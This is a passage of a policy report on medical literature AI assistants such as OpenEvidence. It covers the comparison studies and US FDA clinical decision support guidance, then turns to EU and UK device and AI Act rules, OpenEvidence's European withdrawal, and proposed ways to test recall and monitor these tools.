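OpenEvidence also objected to an updated NOHARM ranking in July 2026 that put a rival product, Doximity Ask, first. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* (Lazarus, 2026) quotes OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, complaining that a rigorous study would not allow retests.

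### A study that could decide between them

The NYU study is good evidence that, in early 2026, physicians preferred frontier models' answers to questions that clinicians at one hospital had asked a chatbot. The Real-POCQi study is good evidence that, by June, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers to questions from its own users. Neither result shows that specialised tools are generally better or worse than frontier models.

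Researchers could start by testing the two missing combinations of questions and rating methods:

| Questions | Answers scored from 1 to 4 | Answers compared side by side |
|---|---|---|
| From NYU Langone's GPT | Frontier models ahead (NYU study) | Not yet tested |
| From OpenEvidence | Not yet tested | OpenEvidence ahead (Real-POCQi study) |

Researchers should collect new answers from current versions of the tools for all four combinations of question set and rating method, and randomly assign physicians from the same pool to each combination. If the winner depends on the questions, both studies may have been right about the questions they used. If it depends on the rating method, researchers would need to learn what physicians value differently when they see two answers together. If OpenEvidence wins all four, it has probably improved since February. If the frontier models win all four,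 they may have improved, or the way OpenEvidence recruited physicians or collected the data may have favored its product.

A larger study should also include questions from a neutral source. Observers could record questions as they arise in clinics, before the clinician chooses a tool. If about a third of comparisons were ties, 1,000 independent comparisons from each question source would be enough to estimate the difference between OpenEvidence's win and loss rates to within about five percentage points.

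An organisation with no stake in the result should collect the answers and pay the raters. Specialists could check each answer against a standard written in advance, while physicians from other fields judge whether it is clear and useful. Some raters should see each product's normal layout, and others should see plain text of similar length.

The study should check citations separately. Reviewers with access to the full papers could judge whether the cited sources support a random sample of claims. For questions that a recent Cochrane review covers, they could also count how many of the trials with contrary results each answer mentions. These checks would test whether a tool gives doctors a fair account of the evidence, which neither comparison did.

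Better answers may not lead to better care. Kucharski describes a study of almost 1,500 patient visits at Kenyan clinics, in which an LLM's recommendations agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time. Clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggested edits to their notes, and when they acted on its advice, they were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations than beneficial ones. Researchers would therefore also need to randomly assign clinicians to different tools and compare the treatments they choose.

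## United States rules for clinical decision support software

A company can offer a literature assistant to doctors in the United States without first showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its answers are accurate, if the tool is not legally a medical device. The federal definition of a device includes software meant for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, which could cover much of the clinical decision support (CDS) software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about patients. Congress narrowed the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016.

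### Four conditions for staying outside device law

CDS software falls outside the definition if it meets all four of the Act's conditions, which the agency interprets in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

| Condition | What the Act requires | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | The software does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors | A program that detects abnormalities in a scan |
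| Medical information | It displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines | A program that tracks readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Professional support | It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | An insulin calculator for patients |
| Independent review | It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software | A program that ranks depression treatments without making the full studies available |

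The conditions apply to each function according to its maker's intended use, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. An assistant that answers typed questions from published papers meets the condition on images, signals and patterns, but it would fail that condition if it interpreted a photograph of a rash. If connected to patient records, it could show blood pressure readings from separate visits beside a guideline and still meet the condition, because the FDA generally does not treat such readings as a pattern.

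Software that fails any of the four conditions is a device, though the FDA does not review every device before sale. Even when a type of software meets all four, the health secretary can return it to device regulation after finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences and giving the public notice and a chance to comment.

### The guidance of January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions. It did not ask for public comment first, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026). Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, described the update as an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation". The guidance describes the agency's current thinking and is not legally binding. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, includes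 the agency's corrections of 29 January.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Failed the professional-support condition | Still fails it, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Urgent decisions | Failed the professional-support condition | Fail the independent-review condition |
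| Automation bias | A concern under professional support | A concern under independent review |
| Information about a patient | What clinicians commonly discuss | Also other relevant information that well-accepted sources support |

The new policy on single recommendations is a form of enforcement discretion, meaning that the software remains a device but the FDA chooses not to apply the rules. For example, the agency does not intend to regulate software that recommends one approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The agency would regulate the same software if it also analysed laboratory signals to diagnose the infection.

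According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the FDA still expects software to list all the appropriate options, and accepts a single option only when no other is appropriate. Hardian Health asks how a company could prove that. For a literature assistant, the proof would depend on the search, because if the tool missed the trials that support a second drug, the first would look like the only choice.

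The FDA only moved its discussion of automation bias, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* correctly notes. Some legal summaries misreport this, including one by Arnold & Porter, who write that the agency removed the discussion. The FDA says automation bias can lead clinicians to follow incorrect advice or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. It considers both errors more likely in urgent situations, when clinicians have too little time to weigh other information.

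Cooley, a law firm, objects that doctors routinely make urgent decisions and that the FDA supports its concern with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. Newer evidence supports the concern but not the FDA's emphasis on urgency, because doctors can miss mistakes even when they have time to review a recommendation. Physicians in the Pakistan trial had an average of more than 12 minutes per case, and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

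### Three questions for one assistant

The guidance gives the example of a program in which a professional enters several drug names and receives information on known interactions. This is nearly the same as a family doctor asking a literature assistant whether two drugs interact. Such a program is not a device if it also meets the independent-review condition. The FDA wants the source to be current and prominent, and suggests a direct link to a site such as DailyMed, which publishes official drug labels. An LLM that answered without providing a source would have trouble meeting this standard.

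The doctor next asks about treatments for an adult with asthma. Software can list or rank the options without falling under device law. If the doctor then asks which drug to prescribe and the assistant names only one, it relies on the FDA's enforcement discretion, which applies only if the alternatives are inappropriate. Many of the agency's examples also mention only FDA-approved treatments, so the status of an answer that recommends an unapproved use is less clear. Doctors may lawfully prescribe drugs for such uses, and a search of the trial literature will often find them.

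Finally, the doctor describes a woman with three months of joint pain and asks for the likely diagnosis. A list of possible diagnoses can meet the professional-support condition. A single diagnosis can qualify for enforcement discretion when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But if the next patient has had chest pain for an hour, the same kind of question may make the assistant a device. For example, the FDA classifies software that uses reported heart tracings and enzyme results to identify a possible heart attack as a device, because the decision is urgent and the output is a specific diagnosis.

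| Question | Likely status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Do these drugs interact? | Not a device if the answer shows a current source | No source for the doctor to review |
| What are the treatment options? | Not a device if the answer gives options and their basis | One recommended drug when others are also appropriate |
| What is the likely diagnosis? | Not a device for a list with its basis; enforcement discretion for one diagnosis when others are highly improbable | An emergency or an uploaded scan |

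### Why open-ended input creates uncertainty

Older decision support software usually has fixed inputs and outputs. A dose calculator might have one box for weight and another for kidney function, so its maker can list everything it does and compare each function with the conditions. A literature assistant has one box that accepts all three of the doctor's questions. Hardian Health says it is unclear whether OpenEvidence and similar products are devices, because nothing stops a user from describing a patient and receiving one specific diagnosis.

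It would help a company to say that it intends its assistant only for finding literature, but the FDA can also consider a product's design and advertising when it determines intended use. About one in seven physicians' questions to OpenEvidence concern diagnosis, so diagnostic use of such tools is hardly accidental. The company also can't easily predict the output, because an LLM might give a list of diagnoses one time and a single diagnosis the next. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that a conversation can also begin with general information and become more directive.

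Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A decision about a heart attack clearly does and one at a yearly check-up does not, but a decision about a suspected infection in an elderly patient could be classed either way.

Developers could reduce the uncertainty by making the assistant always offer several options and refuse questions about emergencies. But adding improbable diagnoses to an obvious one makes an answer less useful, and a refusal may leave a doctor with a slower search when time is short. Many companies have instead kept to uses that seem safely outside the rules. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive in 2026 that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

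### Whether a list of citations shows the basis

The independent-review condition matters most for literature assistants, because they present citations as the basis for their answers. The FDA recommends that companies meet it by explaining in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies, even if the software is proprietary. The answer should also show which patient details the software used and which were missing.

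Two examples in the guidance show that a list of titles may not be enough. In the first, software ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It meets the condition because it explains how the studies were selected, identifies the full reports, summarises the strength of each and shows which ones best match the patient. In the second, software ranks depression treatments in a similar way but fails the condition because it does not make the full reports available or identify the best-matching studies and relevant warnings. An assistant that links only to abstracts, or to articles that the doctor can't open, could therefore also fail, even if every citation is accurate.

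Missing studies are harder for a doctor to detect. If an assistant retrieves only the five positive trials from the earlier asthma example and recommends the treatment, the doctor can open every link and confirm that the papers support the claim, but can't see that three other trials found no benefit.

The company could argue that its assistant meets the condition. The Act requires that a clinician be able to review "the basis for such recommendations", and the assistant based its recommendation on those five trials. On this reading, the law requires an honest account of what the software used, even if its search was incomplete.

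The FDA's interpretation supports the opposite conclusion. The agency says that the inputs behind a recommendation should "not omit material information", and its cancer example includes an account of how the software selected the studies. Three null trials that would reduce the estimated benefit by more than a third are surely material. A bare list of citations therefore probably falls short of the FDA's recommendations when the answer depends on weighing several trials. The company could challenge that view, because the guidance is not binding and the agency may have been thinking mainly of missing patient data.

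OpenEvidence's brief public account of how it chooses sources would add little. A full description of the ranking might show the doctor that the tool favors highly cited papers, which is a reason to search elsewhere, but it would not list the missing trials.

Companies could give clinicians better evidence by publishing their tools' recall on recent Cochrane reviews, with separate figures for trials that found no benefit. This would fit the FDA's recommendation to describe validation results. An assistant could also link to the relevant papers it retrieved but did not use. Showing a short summary first, with that list one click away, would follow the agency's warning against information overload.

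An answer that follows one named guideline can meet the condition more easily, because the guideline panel has usually explained how it found and judged the evidence. This gives companies a reason to rely on guidelines. That reliance would help doctors when a guideline is sound and current, but it could make a new trial that contradicts the guideline harder to find.

The FDA also assumes in its examples that clinicians have "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. It rejects that assumption for emergencies, but a doctor with three minutes between routine appointments can't read five trials either. The guidance separates decisions by urgency, not by whether the doctor has time to check the studies.

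### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The January guidance did not change the FDA's approach to AI. By September 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. On 18 August it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is not draft guidance, and in it the FDA takes no position on whether the ideas would need new legislation.

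Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes its 26 questions and a proposed way of judging risk along two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which ranges from giving information to directing an action, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The second is the harm a wrong output could cause. A summary of asthma trials would be low on the first axis, while an instruction to stop a patient's medicine would be higher and could also do much more harm.

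Generative AI has too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all, so the FDA is considering assessing a system's competency, somewhat as medical schools and licensing bodies assess doctors. Benchmark tests would come first and could measure clinical knowledge, analysis, communication and safe behavior. The second step would be what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. A company might test the system on past patient cases, have clinicians judge its answers, run a prospective study or use "shadow deployment", in which the system processes live cases but its output does not affect care.

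Whether this would help literature assistants depends on what the benchmarks measure. Arnold & Porter's list of abilities from the paper does not specifically include recall or the reporting of contrary results, though the FDA could test both as part of analysis. Shadow deployment would be a good way to test them. An assistant could answer doctors' real questions without showing them the answers, while information specialists searched for the same evidence and counted what the assistant missed.

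The agency also asks whether generalists need more protection than specialists, which matters because physicians often use OpenEvidence outside their field. Another question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which could suit tools whose models and collections change often. Lenz is sceptical because the agency has suggested similar trade-offs for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

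Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not explain which generative AI functions are devices. This is the main question for literature assistants, because even a good competency test would not apply to an assistant outside the device definition.

*GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) was the main business response. The Chamber wants the FDA to decide whether each function is a device before assessing risk, and opposes treating generative AI as a deciding factor. It supports tests of specific tasks but not claims of general "competency", which could make a system seem more capable than it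 is. This is a good argument for testing literature searches directly instead of inferring their quality from a system's medical knowledge.

Lenz objects instead that benchmarks and clinical confirmation are new names for the verification and validation that device makers already carry out. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's work. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their tools because the companies are best placed to evaluate them.

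A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance documents followed years later.

### Hospitals and clinicians

When the FDA does not review a tool, much of the work of checking it falls to hospitals. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. It is voluntary and has seven elements:

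- policies and a governance structure
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- continuing quality monitoring
- voluntary, confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

Quality monitoring for a literature assistant could mean asking it the same questions every month and checking whether its answers include important trials, warnings and retractions. Safety reports would catch fewer of these omissions, because doctors can't report a missing trial they don't know about. A hospital also has to know which tools its staff use, as Mount Sinai's executives discovered with OpenEvidence.

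The American Hospital Association warned the FDA that smaller, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to govern AI, 24x7 reports. Hospitals could share one set of test questions, since an assistant mostly misses the same trials wherever it is used. Each hospital would still have to monitor how its own doctors use the answers.

Malpractice law, which is mostly state law, focuses first on the clinician's conduct. A patient who sues must usually show that the care fell below what a reasonably competent clinician would have provided, and that this caused harm. Following an AI tool is not a defence in itself. Suppose an assistant fails to mention that a drug can cause liver failure. If the official label contains the warning, the doctor will find it hard to justify having missed it. If the only evidence is in one obscure trial, a competent doctor might have missed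 it without AI too, so the patient's claim would be weaker.

Using AI may sometimes protect a doctor from liability. In a 2021 experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2,000 US adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected treatment advice from an AI system. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favorably for accepting the advice. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the doctor. Real juries hear experts and see injured patients, so the experiment is only a rough guide to trial outcomes.

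The patient could also sue the developer, but courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product under product liability law. The developer can also argue that the doctor made the decision, and the independent-review condition may strengthen that argument. To stay outside device law, a company must intend clinicians to use their own judgement, and it can point to the same intention in court. The clinician then bears much of the responsibility for an omission, even though only the company could have measured it.

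### How strict should the rules be?

The best argument for lighter rules is that doctors will look things up anyway. The FDA does not approve textbooks, PubMed searches or advice from colleagues, all of which can be incomplete. In the NOHARM study, advice from even the worst system could have caused severe harm in fewer cases than doing nothing. If review delayed a useful assistant by a year, some patients would receive worse care during that year. Reviewing every update could also leave doctors with older models and evidence. Large companies can afford the process more easily than a university team, so strict rules might also reduce competition.

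Those who want stricter rules can reply that all of a textbook's readers can inspect the same page, while an assistant writes a new answer for each patient. An assistant's omissions may differ between users, and few people outside the company can study them. If no company publishes its tool's recall, customers can't easily choose the tool with the best recall. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards for AI are still too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

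The arguments for speed are strongest for drug interactions and other simple lookups, where a doctor can check the answer against one official source. They are weaker when an assistant selects a few trials from many and recommends a treatment. For that use, the FDA could state that independent review requires an account of how the tool searches and how often it misses relevant studies. Companies could then keep updating their assistants without approval for each change, provided they measured again how often the assistant misses relevant studies and published the result.

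## European Union and United Kingdom rules, and OpenEvidence's withdrawal

In late April 2026, OpenEvidence closed its service to clinicians in the European Union and the United Kingdom. The health-technology site HIStalk reported the decision on 28 April, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*. In its notice, which Martyniuk and McNeil quote, the company cited "mounting regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems" and gave the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) as one example. It also invited users to express their views.

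OpenEvidence did not name any duty it could not meet. In April 2026, the EU's older law on medical devices applied, but most of the AI Act's duties for medical software did not yet. The medical device law also determines whether the strictest part of the AI Act will cover a literature assistant.

### When a literature assistant counts as a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. Under European guidance, the software must also do more than store, transmit or simply search data, and it must serve individual patients. These criteria exclude a searchable archive of journals but cover a program that reads a patient's kidney results and suggests a dose.

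A literature assistant can fall on either side of this distinction. A doctor who asks what trials of dust mite control found is asking a general question, while a doctor who describes a patient and asks which drug to prescribe is asking about an individual. The maker's instructions and advertising help establish the intended purpose. OpenEvidence would have had trouble presenting itself as only a literature search tool, because clinicians can enter case details and some American hospitals connect it to patient records.

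American law exempts some software from medical device law if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. The EU definition of a medical device has no such exemption, so linking to every source would not exempt an assistant there.

The regulation's Rule 11 then sets the risk class of most software according to the harm that a decision based on it could cause:

| Decision that the software informs | Risk class | Who assesses the software before sale |
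|---|---|---|
| No diagnostic or treatment decision | I | The maker |
| A diagnostic or treatment decision | IIa | The maker and a notified body |
| One that could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery | IIb | The maker and a notified body |
| One that could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III | The maker and a notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that EU countries authorise to assess products. Read literally, Rule 11 would put an answer about two drugs that can cause fatal bleeding when taken together in class III. The guidance is less strict for software that only informs a decision, so class IIa or IIb is more likely. Even so, an assistant that answers simple questions about drug interactions could need assessment by a notified body in Europe, though it can often answer them in the United States without counting as a medical device.

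The risk class also determines whether the AI Act treats the software as high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that an AI product is high-risk if it falls under one of the product laws listed in the Act, including the Medical Device Regulation, and if that law requires an outside assessment of the product. An assistant in class IIa or above meets both conditions. Only products that their makers may certify themselves, such as some class I devices, can avoid the high-risk category.

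### What applied in April 2026

If OpenEvidence was a class IIa device, it needed a certificate from a notified body under the Medical Device Regulation, which had applied since 2021. This requirement did not depend on the AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties for devices were not due to apply until 2 August 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Rethinks How to Regulate AI in Medical Devices*. Some of its general duties already applied, including one to ensure that staff understood AI and others for developers of general-purpose models. The developer duties might have covered OpenEvidence's own LLM, depending on how wide a range of tasks it could perform. None of the general duties required the company to prove that its medical answers were accurate.

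The AI Act was therefore probably not the most immediate legal obstacle, although it was uncertain how the Act would apply. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that EU negotiators had expected to agree changes to the Act in late April but could not settle which product laws it should work alongside. The trade association MedTech Europe dates one failed negotiation to 28 April, the day HIStalk reported the withdrawal, though this may be a coincidence. Still, a company deciding whether to pay for certification had good reason to want to know whether it would have to comply with one law or two.

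Money may also have mattered, since companies must pay for certification before a product earns anything, and OpenEvidence depends on advertising. But Landi reports that the company is also expanding in Africa and Asia and has a separate international project with Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia hospital group. Advertising in those markets is unlikely to pay American rates either, so low income alone does not explain the decision well.

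OpenEvidence's withdrawal from the United Kingdom is harder to explain by the law in force at the time. The AI Act is not British law, and device law in Great Britain still follows older European rules that let makers declare much of their software class I without outside assessment. Telehealth and Telecare Aware suggests that UK guidance had been moving in the same direction as the AI Act. The company may also have been unwilling to invest while a national commission was reconsidering the British rules.

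### The AI Act's duties for a high-risk assistant

The Act's duties are general because they must cover products ranging from surgical robots to software that reads scans. The right-hand column below gives examples of how a company could apply these duties to a literature assistant, but the Act does not mention these measures.

| Duty | What the maker must do | Possible application |
|---|---|---|
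| Data quality | Use relevant, representative data for training and testing, and look for bias | Include null trials and less studied patients in test questions |
| Records | Document the system and make it log events automatically | Store which papers each search retrieved and which ones the answer used |
| Transparency | Tell users how accurate the system is and where it is weak | Publish recall, and warn when the tool read only an abstract |
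| Human oversight | Design the system so that users can understand, question and override it | Show relevant papers that the answer left out |
| Monitoring after release | Collect and analyse data on performance in use | Repeat a fixed set of searches after every update |

The logs could be the most useful of these, because a record of every retrieval would let an investigator find out why an answer left out a trial. It would also help a hospital that received a wrong answer and could not reproduce it the next day.

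The Act's duty on data quality covers data used to train, validate and test an AI system, but may not cover the collection a RAG tool searches for its answers. The first chatbot answers about bixonimania, for example, almost certainly drew on live web pages rather than training data. A regulator could still object under the Act's requirements on accuracy and risk management, but would have to argue that the company should have foreseen the problem.

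Human oversight may protect patients less than lawmakers assumed. The Act requires makers to help users stay aware of automation bias. In the CORA study, however, some physicians gave up correct answers even after examining every cited passage, and a warning about automation bias would not have given them the missing evidence.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Reports sometimes confuse two proposals that could have changed how the AI Act treats devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, is now law. The other, which the European Commission published in December 2025, would revise the device regulations and is still pending.

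The European Parliament wanted to put AI requirements for medical devices into device law alone, but the Omnibus negotiators rejected this on 7 May 2026. MedTech Europe complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption after pressure from Germany while medical devices did not. DIGITALEUROPE, another industry association, estimates in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the exemption saves a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year. This is a lobby group's figure for other industries, but a second set of rules would burden a small start-up more than it would OpenEvidence.

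Device makers did get more time. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets these dates, apart from its own publication and entry into force, which come from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the Omnibus, which takes effect three days later |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
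| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring after release |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for AI in areas such as employment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

For devices, this is a one-year delay from the original date of August 2027. MedTech Europe describes it as a two-year delay from August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

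The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit individual AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. Risk management is an obvious candidate, because both laws require it. Until the Commission uses this power, makers will have to plan for both.

The pending revision of device law could change the arrangement again before 2028. Under the December proposal, very little of the AI Act would apply to devices directly, but the Commission could write similar requirements into device law. Hogan Lovells expects the change to remove overlapping legal roles without much effect on how companies have to design their products. OpenEvidence's complaint about uncertainty is still partly justified because, although the starting date is now fixed, companies don't yet know which law will contain the duties.

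Products already on the market in August 2028 can avoid the new duties unless their design changes significantly, in which case all the duties apply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the relevant date is when the first unit of a type and model went on sale, so later units of the same design can also avoid the duties.

This rule suits a scanner better than an online assistant. OpenEvidence introduced three new models in September 2026, and replacing the LLM would probably count as a significant change. Adding the week's new papers to the collection probably would not, although they can also change the answers. The exemption could also discourage improvements, since a company might put off replacing an old search system with one that has better recall to avoid a full assessment under the AI Act.

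### The United Kingdom's 44 recommendations

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, set up a national commission in September 2025 to rethink the rules for AI in healthcare. A hospital doctor and a general practitioner led it. The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

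HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73% of respondents to the commission's research disagreed that the existing rules were enough to ensure safety and performance, and 61% considered the requirements for clinical evidence insufficient. People who answer such surveys may be more worried than most, but the commission reached a similar conclusion about self-declared software. It found that many AI products enter the market as class I, so regulators know little about their risks and benefits.

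None of the recommendations that HTN describes is specifically about general-purpose models or tools that answer clinical questions. Several could affect both:

| Recommendation | Possible effect on a literature assistant |
|---|---|
| Clarify the definition of a medical device | Companies would know whether summarising trials for one patient's case counts |
| Address the known limits of self-declared class I | An assistant might need a check by someone other than its maker |
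| Allow regulators to authorise planned changes in advance | A company could agree how to retest the tool before it replaces the LLM |
| Create staged authorisation | Well-prepared hospitals could use a tool while its maker gathers more evidence |
| Require more regular performance reports, with fines for breaking the law | A company might have to disclose a fall in accuracy |

The definition matters most, because the other recommendations mainly concern products that count as devices. The MHRA already does not regulate software that listens to consultations if it is intended solely to transcribe or summarise them, or to draft letters or suggest codes, for a clinician to review. This is a weak precedent for literature assistants, although their makers could argue that summarising papers for a clinician to review is no different. A doctor who hasn't read the trials can't notice that one is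 missing from a summary, whereas a doctor can notice errors in the summary of a consultation they attended.

A company that does not intend its general-purpose chatbot for medical use can stay outside device law, even though doctors ask the chatbot the same questions they would ask a specialised tool. A clearer definition could help by stating when a company must take widespread medical use into account. A definition that covered only products advertised to clinicians would regulate the specialised tools but not their closest substitutes.

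The commission also wants to share responsibility more fairly, through contracts between makers and healthcare providers that set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not solely responsible once a tool is in use. For a literature assistant, a contract could require the company to report which relevant trials its tool missed in testing, and require the hospital to train its doctors to search elsewhere. This would work better for tools that hospitals buy than for free apps that doctors install themselves. The shared guidance for American hospitals has the same weakness.

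The UK government has accepted a plan for regulating healthcare AI, but the law has not yet changed. Robinson (2026) reports in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* that the MHRA's draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices is due in December 2026, and a timetable for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027. The agency has also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, in which developers and regulators test ways of supervising new products. This phase will examine how to monitor AI devices once they are in use.

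### DR.INFO and the meaning of a CE mark

European clinicians can still use DR.INFO, an assistant from Synduct. The website iatroX lists it as a CE-certified medical device available in the EU and the UK. It offers drug databases with doses and interactions, works in more than 12 European languages, and has a free version and a paid one at €9.92 a month. DR.INFO shows that a company can offer a clinical assistant certified as a medical device without charging users much.

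A CE mark is the maker's declaration that a product meets the applicable EU rules. For a device in class IIa or higher, a notified body has also reviewed the evidence, and that body's four-digit number appears beside the mark. Self-declared software has no such number, so a doctor who sees only the words "CE-certified" should check for one.

The assessment covers whether a device is safe and does what its maker intends. The maker must manage risks, control how it develops the software and support its claims with clinical evidence. If it promises correct doses, it must have evidence about doses. Device law sets no common exam or minimum recall for clinical assistants and does not require comparison with rival tools. Makers of most software do not have to publish a summary of their clinical evidence. A doctor therefore cannot tell from the mark alone whether DR.INFO finds more of the relevant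 trials than OpenEvidence, or whether it warns about retracted ones.

### Access lost and protection gained

Telehealth and Telecare Aware argues that the withdrawal hurts European doctors by "blocking a reliable source of information". OpenEvidence's references almost always exist, but the tool handled retracted papers poorly. European doctors lost a fast and useful tool, though nobody outside the company had measured its omissions well.

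How much protection patients gained depends on what their doctors use instead of OpenEvidence. The maker of a certified assistant must by law manage its risks and monitor its performance. Doctors who return to guidelines and PubMed may search more carefully but less often. Those who turn to a general chatbot without search get more fabricated references and no more protection from device law. If most doctors did that, the rules would have removed one unassessed tool and increased the use of others.

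Hospitals could find out which of these happened by checking their network records for the sites clinicians visited before and after late April. A sudden change would be easy to see because the withdrawal took effect everywhere at about the same time. Comparing the answers doctors received with Cochrane reviews would then show whether their information had improved. An effect on patients would be much harder to detect, because one search tool influences only a small share of treatment decisions.

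Europe's approach is easiest to justify for assistants that recommend a treatment for a particular patient, because their makers can test them once on behalf of thousands of doctors who don't have time to check each answer. It is harder to justify for tools that only find papers. No regulator has to approve an ordinary search engine with poor recall before doctors can use it, and a long certification process may keep them from using a better tool.

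Neither these laws nor the reported UK recommendations specifically require a company to test recall, the balance between positive and contrary results, or the handling of retracted papers. The AI Act comes closest, because it will require makers to declare how accurate their systems are. But a maker could choose a measure such as exam scores, which don't show whether a system leaves out relevant trials.

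In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) writes that the UK, the EU and the US shifted oversight in 2026 from approval towards real-world use, and that patients will benefit only if regulators enforce and fund the monitoring. A decline in an AI system's performance can go unnoticed for months. With literature assistants, it could go unnoticed for much longer if regulators relied on user complaints, so monitoring has to include deliberate searches for known trials and retractions.

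Regulators could add such tests without new legislation. The Commission must publish a voluntary template for monitoring plans by September 2027 and could include the tests in it. In its guidance on changes to AI devices, the MHRA could expect companies to repeat the tests whenever they replace an LLM or change a ranking. When a maker claims that its assistant gives doctors the current evidence, notified bodies can already ask what share of that evidence the assistant finds.
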